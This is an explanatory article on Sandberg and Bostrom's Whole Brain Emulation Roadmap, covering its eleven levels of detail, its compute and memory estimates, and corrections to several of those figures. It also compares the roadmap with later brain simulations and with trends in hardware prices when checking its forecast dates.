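# Sandberg and Bostrom's Levels of Brain Emulation and Their Compute Estimates

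## The roadmap and its eleven levels of detail

Whole brain emulation, popularly called "uploading", is a hypothetical technology in which software models a particular brain's internal causal workings closely enough to behave essentially as that brain would. In 2008 the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, both at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a technical report on what building an emulation would take. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* covers scanning, image processing, neural modelling and computer hardware. It centres on a list of eleven levels of detail at which someone might copy a brain, with estimates of the memory and computing power that most of them would need.

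The roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The institute invited specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology, and kept ethics and the philosophy of mind off the agenda. Sandberg and Bostrom then took a whitepaper that had circulated among the participants and incorporated their suggested additions. They asked readers to treat the result "only as a first draft".

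Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part, later said in an interview that those involved more or less agreed it was not a roadmap, because it laid out no concrete plan for getting to an emulation (Muehlhauser, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, 2014). "Feasibility study" would perhaps have been a better label. Carboncopies later reconvened some of the original participants to begin an update (*Oxford Roadmap Review*, 2019), but the organisers of a further Oxford meeting still knew of no comprehensive evaluation since 2008 (Foresight Institute, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, 2023).

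### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where one machine can run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict definition in a footnote. A system has a state x that changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that it reproduces the first system's inner workings as well as its outputs.

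A brain emulation probably can't meet the strict standard, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system two nearly identical starting states soon lead to different histories. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Under this standard, an emulated person might say something different from what the original would have said, as long as the original could have said it.

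For the rest of the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom use a looser definition, in which an emulation has all the relevant properties of a system, while a simulation has only some of them. This definition depends on which properties count as relevant. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the bits in memory and how the processor changes them, and ignores the voltages in the chips, but nobody yet has an equivalent list of relevant properties for a brain.

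*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

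On this view, an emulator's builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the local update rules, which describe how each part changes from moment to moment in response to its neighbours. They would not need to know how the brain produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption "non-organicism". For example, synchronised oscillations may turn out to matter for binding perceptions together. If they arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a model that gets those properties right will oscillate too, even if nobody knows what the oscillations are for.

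Sandberg and Bostrom qualify the assumption of non-organicism. Researchers still need some theory to recognise which data matter, and some understanding of higher-level brain function to test whether an emulation works. Koene accepted the assumption but thought the roadmap had skipped the hard part, which he calls system identification: working out what function a component carries out from the signals that go into and come out of it. Under non-organicism, researchers have to understand the brain's parts rather than the whole, which is still hard when there are many kinds of parts.

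### Scale separation

A list of parts has to stop at some level of detail. A model of neurons leaves out the molecules inside them, and this works only if the molecules' behaviour makes no difference beyond what the model already captures. The roadmap's term for this condition is scale separation, which means that one can predict what happens at a larger or slower scale without modelling the smaller or faster one.

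Some systems have scale separation, which means their large-scale behavior can be modeled without simulating the smaller scales. In a laser, atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but the growth and decay of the laser's modes can be modeled accurately using the modes alone. Similarly, one can follow a program's logic without following the computer's electric currents. In a 2009 talk, Sandberg added the example of a gas, whose molecular motions average out into pressure and volume. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies feed into large ones, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small-scale flow too.

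Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances in a brain can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. That is some reason for worry, but the experiment is limited evidence about finer scales, because a model that includes every neuron could reproduce the effect without including any molecules.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several possible cut-offs. A model might replace the detailed chemistry of a synapse with a simplified account of its effect on signals. At the next finer level, it might track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could stop at minicolumns, which are vertical groups of about a hundred cortical neurons, and ignore the neurons inside. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no usable cut-off, because influences from below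 whatever scale the modellers chose would keep changing the result. Modellers could still build interesting simulations of particular phenomena, but none would reproduce the causal structure of the whole brain.

### The levels

The eleven levels are the candidate stopping points. John Fiala introduced the hierarchy at the workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. The levels are numbered from coarse to fine, which can confuse readers because Sandberg and Bostrom call the coarse, low-numbered levels "higher".

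| Level | Name | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing in high-level terms, as in classic AI programs |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional modules, joined by a wiring map common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | Neurons or groups of neurons and their connections, with activity as an average over time |
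| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual neurons that fire discrete pulses, and synapses whose state changes |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds the electrical state of the cell membrane: ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of cell chemistry |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
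| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds the ways in which protein chains have joined into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds where those units sit, and the internal geometry of the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Adds the position of each molecule, or models the mechanics of every molecule in the brain |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

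Each level from 5 to 10 keeps what the previous level has and adds something. Levels 1 to 3 are different kinds of model, so adding detail to a classic AI program does not turn it into a map of brain regions. Level 4 falls between these two groups. Sandberg and Bostrom describe it as level 3 plus firing properties, but tracking every pulse makes level 3's averages unnecessary.

Level 3 represents synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, only coarsely. The storage estimates allow for 10^13 connections at this level and 10^15 at level 4, so each level 3 connection stands in for about a hundred synapses. Each connection has only a weight (a number for its strength) and perhaps one more variable.

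At level 4 (spiking neural network), the model includes the state of each synapse, which receives pulses at specific times and changes with use. Repeated firing can make a synapse temporarily less likely to release neurotransmitter (depression) or more likely (facilitation). Models usually represent this with one to three extra state variables, which the software must store and update. They can also include lasting changes, since some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of the two neurons they connect fired first, with a precision finer than five milliseconds.

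Level 5 (electrophysiology) treats the synapse as a compartment, a small piece of neuron with one voltage. The model now follows ion channels that open within a tenth of a millisecond, the currents through them, and the build-up of ions such as calcium. Level 6 (metabolome) also tracks the amounts of neurotransmitter and other small molecules. Level 7 (proteome) adds the receptors that bind the transmitter and the enzymes that remodel the synapse after heavy use. Sandberg and Bostrom cite about 200 chemical species involved in synaptic change, and a database of some 3,000 human proteins associated with synapses, many of which may play no part in signalling.

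The next two levels add the state and location of those proteins. At level 8 (states of protein complexes), the model distinguishes a receptor's separate parts from the assembled receptor. At level 9 (distribution of complexes), it also tracks whether the receptor sits in the membrane facing the other neuron or inside the cell. Level 10 tracks individual molecules, because many synapses sit on spines, tiny protrusions that hold so few copies of some molecules that chance can decide whether a chemical switch flips. However, Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that modeling the statistics of such events could be enough.

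A single scale of levels makes several kinds of detail increase together. A model could have a perfect wiring map and very crude neurons, or the reverse, and a level number would not describe either very well. Zanichelli and colleagues replace the single scale with seven separate ones, including scales for wiring accuracy, variety of cell types, amount of plasticity and treatment of neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how neurons signal).

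### What each level costs

Moving down the list reduces the understanding required but introduces other difficulties. The basic mechanics of molecules is well understood, the biophysics of membranes is complicated, and what a whole brain area computes is more complicated still. The coarse levels also need a fairly small amount of very complex data, such as the content of someone's mental processes, which no one knows how to extract from a scan. Sandberg added in his talk that someone who combined a vision system, a hearing system and a decision system would need a deep understanding of brains to make it work, and the result would still not correspond to any particular brain.

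At the fine levels, by contrast, each fact is simple (this kind of molecule, at this place), but there are enormous numbers to collect, and the computing demand rises from about 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) at level 3 to 10^43 at level 10. Level 11 may be impossible in principle, perhaps more because of quantum limits on scanning than because of a shortage of computers. The middle levels are attractive because neither the difficulties of the coarse levels nor those of the fine levels are prohibitive there. That is a reason to hope that the brain's cut-off lies in the middle, but it isn't evidence that it does.

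### Success criteria

The roadmap has a second numbered list, which grades achievement. Readers easily confuse it with the first, partly because Sandberg and Bostrom head the number column "Level" in both tables. Criterion 1a is a parts list for a given size scale, 1b is a complete three-dimensional scan of a brain, and 2 is a database that combines them. None of these is an emulation. Criterion 3 requires a running model that shows basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep. Criterion 4 requires the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, and criterion 5 requires activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other, with most of its memories and skills intact. The last three are 6a, filling a social role such as a job; 6b, having the same kind of conscious experience as the original brain; and 6c, being a continuation of the original person. Sandberg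 and Bostrom mostly leave those three aside.

The levels and criteria describe, respectively, how finely a model represents the brain and how much it succeeds in doing. For example, a level 5 model with badly measured synapses might meet criterion 3 by sleeping convincingly, yet remember nothing of the person's life. Scale separation connects the two lists through the hypothesis that, at some level of detail, a complete enough database (criterion 2) is sufficient to meet one or more of the higher criteria.

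### What the workshop participants thought

Sandberg and Bostrom report an informal poll on how much detail an emulation would need. The consensus "appeared to be" levels 4 to 6, from spiking neural networks to the metabolome. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, although most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once researchers understood the basics. This makes sense, since the first builders would not know which details they could safely drop.

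Fiala thought that emulation likely needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain. He thought it would probably take level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell, protein-level adaptation and the randomness of synapses contribute to the brain's computations. Other participants put the minimum for individual brains at level 5. The roadmap therefore concentrates on levels 4 to 6.

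The poll deserves little weight. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name but give no count of the votes, so the four dissenters may have been a sizeable share of the room. The economist Robin Hanson, who attended, described the meeting in *Scientists as Parrots* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He counted about a dozen attendees, most of them scientists who scan and model brains, and found them mostly excited and optimistic. They had accepted an invitation to spend two days on brain emulation, and anyone who thought the idea hopeless had little reason to come.

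According to Hanson, the scientists also resisted a consensus statement with more precise expectations about feasibility and progress. They feared losing funding, because they normally described their research to grant agencies in other terms. An informal poll avoided that risk and probably drew franker answers, but it also meant that hardly anyone had to defend a number in print.

Koene's view might not have fitted the poll's format. In 2014 he said, as "strictly a hunch", that an emulation would work mostly at one level but in more detail in some places or at some times. He asked that nobody record his answer as "spiking neural networks".

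## How the memory and computing figures are calculated

Sandberg and Bostrom get their estimates from two multiplications:

- memory = entities × bytes per entity
- computing speed = entities × operations per update × updates per second

An entity is the most numerous component of the model. At the coarse levels the entities are connections, and at successively finer levels they are compartments, chemical concentrations, and finally single molecules. The speeds are those needed to run the emulation in real time. A slower computer could still run the model at a fraction of that speed, but a computer with too little memory couldn't hold it.

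| Level | Entities | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Brain region connectivity | 10^7 connections among 10^5 regions | 0.00003 | ? | ? | ? |
| 3 Analog network population | 10^13 connections among 10^8 populations | 50 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 Spiking neural network | 10^15 connections among 10^11 neurons | 8,000 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
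| 5 Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments × 10 state variables | 10,000 | 10^3 "per ms" | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 Metabolome | 10^16 compartments × 10^2 metabolites | 10^6 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7 Proteome | 10^16 compartments × 10^3 proteins and metabolites | 10^7 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 States of protein complexes | 10^16 compartments × 10^3 proteins × 10 states | 10^8 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
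| 9 Distribution of complexes | 10^16 compartments × 10^3 proteins and metabolites × 100 states or locations | 10^9 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Sandberg and Bostrom give almost no figures for level 1 (computational module) and level 11 (quantum). A brain might contain 100 to 1,000 computational modules, but nobody knows what each would have to store or do. At level 11 the entities would be about 10^26 atoms, or a smaller number of molecules that carry quantum states. Storing those states would take quantum bits rather than bytes, so the formulas don't apply. Level 2 (brain region connectivity) has a memory figure because a wiring map has a definite size. It has no computing figure, presumably because nobody knows what a region computes.

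### Level 4: spiking neural network

The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, and at 10^4 synapses each that makes 10^15 connections. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes per connection, of which 4 record where it leads and 4 hold state variables such as the synapse's strength. The product is 8 × 10^15 bytes, or 8,000 terabytes. The neurons themselves hardly matter, since even at 100 bytes each they would add only 10 terabytes. (Four bytes can in fact tell apart only about 4.3 billion targets, so labelling every neuron would take a fifth byte or some form of local addressing.)

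The number of updates per second is based on the timing of spikes, the pulses that neurons fire. Sandberg and Bostrom think the evidence that exact timing matters is incomplete, but they know of many brain processes that could be sensitive to it. They therefore cautiously assume that an emulation needs time-steps shorter than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds, which the table lists as 1,000 updates per second.

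Multiplying 10^15 connections by 10 operations and 1,000 updates per second gives 10^19 FLOP/s, but the table lists 10^18. Either the number of operations should be 1 or the total is ten times too low, and the roadmap doesn't show which.

The 10 looks more like an operation count for a simple neuron than for a synapse. In 2004 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich compared how many operations different neuron models need to simulate one millisecond, and the roadmap reprints his figures. An integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold, takes 5 operations and can reproduce 3 of the firing features on his list. His own model takes 13 operations and reproduces 21 features. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the ion currents through the membrane, takes 1,200 operations.

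At 10 operations per millisecond each, all 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of the corrected total. Nearly all of the level 4 estimate is therefore for synapses, and it depends on a per-synapse figure that is less well supported than the per-neuron figure. Zanichelli and colleagues later found that there was still far less published work on the computation needed for synapse models than for neuron models, although synapses often account for most of the total. They also report that Izhikevich's model can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond when high accuracy is needed, which removes much of its advantage over Hodgkin-Huxley.

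### Level 5: electrophysiology

At level 5, the number of entities depends on how finely the modeller divides each neuron into compartments. A voltage that spreads passively along a nerve fibre fades over a characteristic distance, typically 2 to 5 millimetres. Modellers usually make each compartment a tenth to a twentieth of that length, so that the voltage in neighbouring compartments differs by only about 5%. But neurons branch heavily, and the gaps between branches are so short that compartments have to be about 10 micrometres long or less. Sandberg and Bostrom use roughly one compartment per synapse, for a total of 10^15.

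With ten state variables per compartment at one byte each, the memory comes to 10^16 bytes, or 10,000 terabytes. That is only a quarter more than at level 4, where each synapse already takes 8 bytes. One byte can hold only 256 values, and storing the variables at the 32-bit precision that Zanichelli and colleagues assume would quadruple the memory required.

The computing demand grows much faster than the memory. Ion channels open within about 0.1 milliseconds, so the model needs 10,000 updates per second. Each compartment needs about as many operations as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, which the table gives as roughly 10^3 per millisecond. The printed total of 10^22 FLOP/s is 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4. But the 10^3 already covers all ten updates in a millisecond, so it should be multiplied by the 1,000 milliseconds in a second, which gives 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^3, or 10^21 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom seem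 to have used the number of operations per millisecond as if it were the number per update.

As a cross-check, an appendix to the roadmap collects earlier estimates of the brain's capacity, made by multiplying the number of synapses by firing rates, scaling up from the retina, or working back from the brain's energy use. The last row gives Sandberg and Bostrom's own calculation, for 10^11 neurons with 10^4 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments each, at 1,200 operations per compartment per millisecond. They print 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but this omits the conversion from milliseconds to seconds. Including it gives 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which agrees with the corrected figure for level 5.

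The memory figure in the same row is much further off. Each compartment has 4 variables and 10 parameters at one byte each, or 112 bits, so 10^15 compartments need 1.12 × 10^17 bits. The printed figure is 1.12 × 10^28, which is too large by a factor of exactly 10^11, as though someone had multiplied by the number of neurons twice. At that size, a model of membrane voltages would need more memory than a level 10 model that represents every molecule in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless repeat 1.12 × 10^28 bits as the top of the roadmap's range for storage.

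Sandberg and Bostrom describe their inputs as "merely order of magnitude estimates" and "quite debatable", and these tenfold errors are small beside the other uncertainties. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28. In forecasting, a tenfold error moves a date by a few years. But the errors at levels 4 and 5 go in opposite directions. As printed, electrophysiology needs 10,000 times as much computing as a spiking neural network, and after correction it needs 100 times as much. The correction therefore matters to anyone using the table to judge how much more computing would be needed if emulation required the finer level.

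The level 6 (metabolome) figure of 10^25 could also be too high, by as much as a factor of a hundred. At level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^3 operations for a whole compartment. At level 6, they assume the same 10^3 for each of a hundred metabolites inside it, but updating one concentration may well take fewer operations than updating a full set of ion currents.

The number of compartments is an even bigger uncertainty. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the view that two to five per neuron are often enough to capture how a neuron's branches interact with its cell body. With five, the model would still be level 5, but the neurons in a human brain would need about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, not counting synapses. That is less than a thousandth of 10^21.

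### What the multiplication leaves out

In the tables, every synapse gets an update at every time-step, whether or not a spike has arrived. Real simulators usually do less work than that. Elsewhere in the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom quote a cost formula from a review of simulators by Romain Brette and colleagues. For each second of brain time, the cost is about

c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

where N is the number of neurons, dt the time-step, F the average firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. The first term is the cost of updating every neuron at every step, at c_U per update. The second is the cost of delivering spikes, at c_P each.

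With a firing rate of one spike per second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, simulating a human brain takes 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 spike deliveries per second. If each of these takes ten operations, the total is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 1/500 of the corrected figure for level 4. This saving is possible when a synapse changes predictably between spikes, because the program can then wait until the next spike to calculate the synapse's state. It is much harder to achieve in a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, whose voltage and currents change continuously. The saving is smaller if neurons fire more often.

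Some programs update neurons, as well as synapses, only when a spike arrives. Sandberg and Bostrom expect little benefit from this, because a neuron with 10,000 inputs each firing once a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds anyway. Zanichelli and colleagues think event-driven methods could cut the computing demand by a few orders of magnitude, but they are comparing with programs that update every synapse at every step, so the two views are compatible.

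Neither the tables nor Brette's formula includes the time it takes to move data. At level 4, a processor that updates every synapse 1,000 times a second has to read 8,000 terabytes each time, or 8 × 10^18 bytes per second. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. Those nodes have a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about twice the roadmap's estimate for level 4, but their fast memory can deliver only about 1.5 × 10^17 bytes per second. Reading all the synapses once per time-step would therefore take about 54 seconds for each second of brain time. The fast memory also holds only about 1,200 terabytes, far less than the 8,000 needed.

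Feng and colleagues avoided most of that traffic by accessing synapses only when spikes reached them. They simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons with 100 trillion synapses at a sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' peak. Delivering a spike requires fetching data from scattered places in memory but very little arithmetic, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

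Spikes also have to travel between processors. In the LineShine simulation, each of nearly 300,000 processes sent spikes to an average of about 19,000 others. The average message was 357 bytes long, but network links reach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. Feng and colleagues partly compensated for this by using the time a signal takes to travel along a nerve fibre, which averages 76 time-steps in their model. During that delay, the software can bundle messages and send them while the processors do other work.

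AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures this traffic instead of arithmetic. TEPS (traversed edges per second) is a benchmark that measures how fast a computer can follow the links of a huge random network. The nearest equivalent in a brain is the number of signals that cross synapses each second. AI Impacts takes 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, each active 0.1 to 2 times a second on average, and gets 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. This is the F × N × p of Brette's formula, with fewer synapses than in the roadmap. The benchmark record in late 2014 was 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, already within this range.

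AI Impacts also converts the result into FLOP/s, using the ratio between the two measures in existing supercomputers, and gets roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. This is the computing speed of a machine that would usually have enough internal communication, not a count of the operations in a brain model. The benchmark is also only loosely comparable to a brain. Each node in its test networks has about 32 links, while a neuron has several thousand, and the estimate leaves out all communication inside neurons. AI Impacts treats the estimate as a lower bound on the communication that a simulation with neural connections and firing would need.

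### Newer estimates and large simulations

Zanichelli and colleagues redo the calculation for two kinds of model. The simpler model has integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses that respond to each spike with a current of fixed shape. The other has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, with synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with repeated use. Neither includes long-term plasticity, so an emulation built this way couldn't form new memories.

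In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) find that a fruit fly's brain would fit on a single modern graphics processor. They estimate that a mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and that a human brain would need 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes and about 10^19 FLOP/s. The computing figure for the human brain happens to equal the corrected figure for level 4.

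By this estimate, raw arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues note that one AI company's cluster could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s at the low precision they assume for brain models. They see memory capacity and the connections between chips as the main bottlenecks for mammalian brains, partly because both have improved far more slowly than processors.

A simulation of the mouse cortex tests how much computing a detailed level 5 model needs in practice. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan announced that an international team had simulated 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the supercomputer Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov, a team member who also co-wrote the 2025 report, told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments. The program took at most 32 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity.

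Feng and colleagues give an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the Fugaku simulation. If that speed and the 32-fold slowdown belong to the same run, simulating one second of mouse cortex took about 2.3 × 10^17 operations. This is 23 to 47 times as many as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for one second of the entire mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Most of the difference probably comes from the Fugaku simulation's use of hundreds of compartments per neuron rather than five.

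The same run cost about 9 million operations per synapse. At that rate a human brain would need about 10^21 FLOP/s with 10^14 synapses, or 10^22 with the roadmap's 10^15. An older simulation that Sandberg and Bostrom describe leads to a similar place. In 2006 a team ran 22 million six-compartment neurons and 11 billion synapses on an IBM supercomputer with a nominal speed of 1.15 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and one second of activity took 5,942 seconds. That works out at about 6 million operations per synapse. (Sandberg and Bostrom give 1,045, but they divide the machine's speed by the number of synapses without allowing for the slowdown.)

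The roadmap's figure for level 5 is a fairly good order-of-magnitude estimate, though partly by luck. The Fugaku model had far fewer compartments per neuron than the roadmap's 10,000, but each one needed tens of times more operations than Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 per millisecond.

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain are so far much simpler. RIKEN, the Japanese institute that hosts Fugaku, reports a spiking simulation from 2022 with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses. In 2024 Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. The LineShine simulation has twice as many synapses, but their strengths never change. Its main phase took roughly 2,900 seconds to compute, but Feng and colleagues don't state how much brain time that covered, so one can't calculate the slowdown.

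Feng and colleagues also saved memory with a method that an emulation couldn't use. They draw the synapses in their model at random, so the software can regenerate them from a seed number whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. Izhikevich had used the same idea in 2005 to simulate 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, which took 50 days for each second of brain time. Sandberg and Bostrom judged his method "rather ill suited for brain emulation". A particular person's synapses aren't drawn at random, so an emulation of that person has to store them.

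## From computing estimates to forecast dates

Converting a computing requirement into a date requires a budget and an assumption about how fast computing gets cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom allow $1 million for hardware, with a correction for a "Manhattan project" that spends $1 billion, and assume that the price trends of 2008 continue unchanged. The date for each level is the first year in which the budget would buy hardware fast enough to run that level's model in real time.

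### Two price trends

An appendix to the roadmap gives two formulas for the speed that a dollar buys in year t, in millions of FLOP/s (MFLOPS) and at 2007 prices:

- commodity computers: 2.33 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/5.6)
- supercomputers: 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

The 5.6 and the 3.7 are decade times, the number of years a trend takes to grow tenfold. The 5.6 comes from data on instructions per second. FLOP/s had grown slightly more slowly than instructions per second, so Sandberg and Bostrom multiply the exponent by 0.88, which makes the effective decade time about 6.4 years.

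By the first formula, $1 million of commodity computers delivered 2.33 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 2007. Level 4 (spiking neural network) needs 10^18 FLOP/s, or 5.6 orders of magnitude more. At 6.4 years per order of magnitude, $1 million buys that much in late 2042, which matches the roadmap's date of 2042. The same calculation reproduces the commodity dates for level 5 (electrophysiology) and level 6 (metabolome).

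| Level | FLOP/s | Commodity date, as printed | Supercomputer date, as printed | Supercomputer formula at $1 million | Supercomputer formula at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 | 2015 |
| 5 Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 | 2030 |
| 6 Metabolome | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 | 2041 |

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that exact requirements hardly matter, because a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by only about five years. That is a fair point about errors in the requirement, since correcting level 4 to 10^19 FLOP/s moves its commodity date from 2042 to 2049. An error in the time computing takes to grow tenfold shifts the date more, because it applies to every factor of ten still to come. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate this time at 5.6 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8.7 years, which puts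 the level 4 date between 2029 and 2062.

### The supercomputer column

The roadmap's printed supercomputer dates do not follow from its supercomputer formula. At a budget of $1 million, the formula gives 2026, 2041 and 2052 for the three levels, seven or eight years later than the printed dates. A budget of $100 million reproduces all eight dates in the column to within a year. Roadrunner, the Los Alamos supercomputer that Sandberg and Bostrom used to calibrate the formula, cost about $100 million, so they probably started from the speed of the whole machine and forgot to scale it down to $1 million.

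The slip is easier to see in the correction for a $1 billion project. Sandberg and Bostrom say to subtract 11.1 years, or three decade times, from the supercomputer dates, which would put level 4 in about 2008. At Roadrunner's price, $1 billion bought about 10^16 FLOP/s that year, a hundredth of what level 4 needs.

The decade time of 3.7 years is also doubtful. It comes from the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers that records their speeds but not their prices. Those machines were getting faster partly because newer ones had more processors, which cost more money. Sandberg and Bostrom mention both the extra processors and the missing prices, but still use 3.7 years as the decade time for performance per dollar.

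### What $1 million buys in 2026

The recalculated date for level 4 at $1 million is 2026, so the trend can be checked against recent hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Bit-operations are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so dividing by 16 gives the speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s for $1 million. Performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, $1 million would buy about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s at the end of 2026, an eighth of the 10^18 that level 4 requires, and would buy the full amount in early 2032.

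Even this overstates how much computing a dollar buys, because the prices cover chips without servers or networks and the speeds are theoretical peaks. Most of the 16-bit speed comes from circuits that multiply matrices, which are of little use for neuron equations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $26,000 in 2025 and reaches 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At that precision, $1 million of H100s gives about 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

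The Top500 benchmark uses 64-bit arithmetic, so the fairest comparison with Roadrunner is another supercomputer. Zanichelli and colleagues give El Capitan's speed as 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and the typical cost of a leading supercomputer as $600 million. If El Capitan cost that much, $1 million bought 2.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s in late 2024. The supercomputer formula predicts about 130 times that, while the commodity formula predicts 1.5 × 10^15, about half as much. Adjusting for inflation since 2007 would raise El Capitan's figure by about half. From Roadrunner to El Capitan, performance per dollar grew tenfold about every 6.7 years, close to the commodity trend's 6.4.

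The dates in the cautious column have therefore held up well, but those in the optimistic column have not, at least at high precision. At 16 bits, the printed date of 2019 was right for a $100 million machine. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) lists a graphics processor with about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000, so 10,000 of them would have reached 10^18 FLOP/s for about $100 million. Nobody knows what precision an emulation would need, but Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic in their estimates.

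The forecast dates for memory have been less accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory per dollar to grow tenfold every 4.8 years, so that $1 million would buy enough to hold a level 4 model by 2019. The same $1 million of H100s has about 3 terabytes of fast memory, and level 4 needs 8,000 terabytes. Ordinary memory is cheaper, but not by the factor of more than 2,000 needed to close that gap.

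### Sandberg's 2014 model

A single date per level hides how uncertain the inputs are. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the dates with a probability distribution. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each unknown, works out the result, and repeats this many times. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs goes as follows:

1. Pick the level of detail that emulation requires, from a bell curve centred near level 5 (electrophysiology) with a spread of about one level, and take the computing requirement from the roadmap.
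2. Pick a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely.
3. Pick a future for computing prices. Each future is an S-shaped curve, fitted to a random resample of historical data, that rises roughly exponentially and then levels off. The hardware is ready when the budget buys the required speed.
4. Pick a year within the next 30 when large-scale work on scanning begins. Success takes 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 10.
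5. Pick how long neuroscientists need, from the same starting year, to learn to turn a scan into a working model. This delay has a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Date the emulation to the year when the last of the three (hardware, scanning and neuroscience) is ready.

The median arrival date is 2064. A quarter of the successful runs give a date before 2053, and a quarter give one after 2080. Only 2.4% succeed before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

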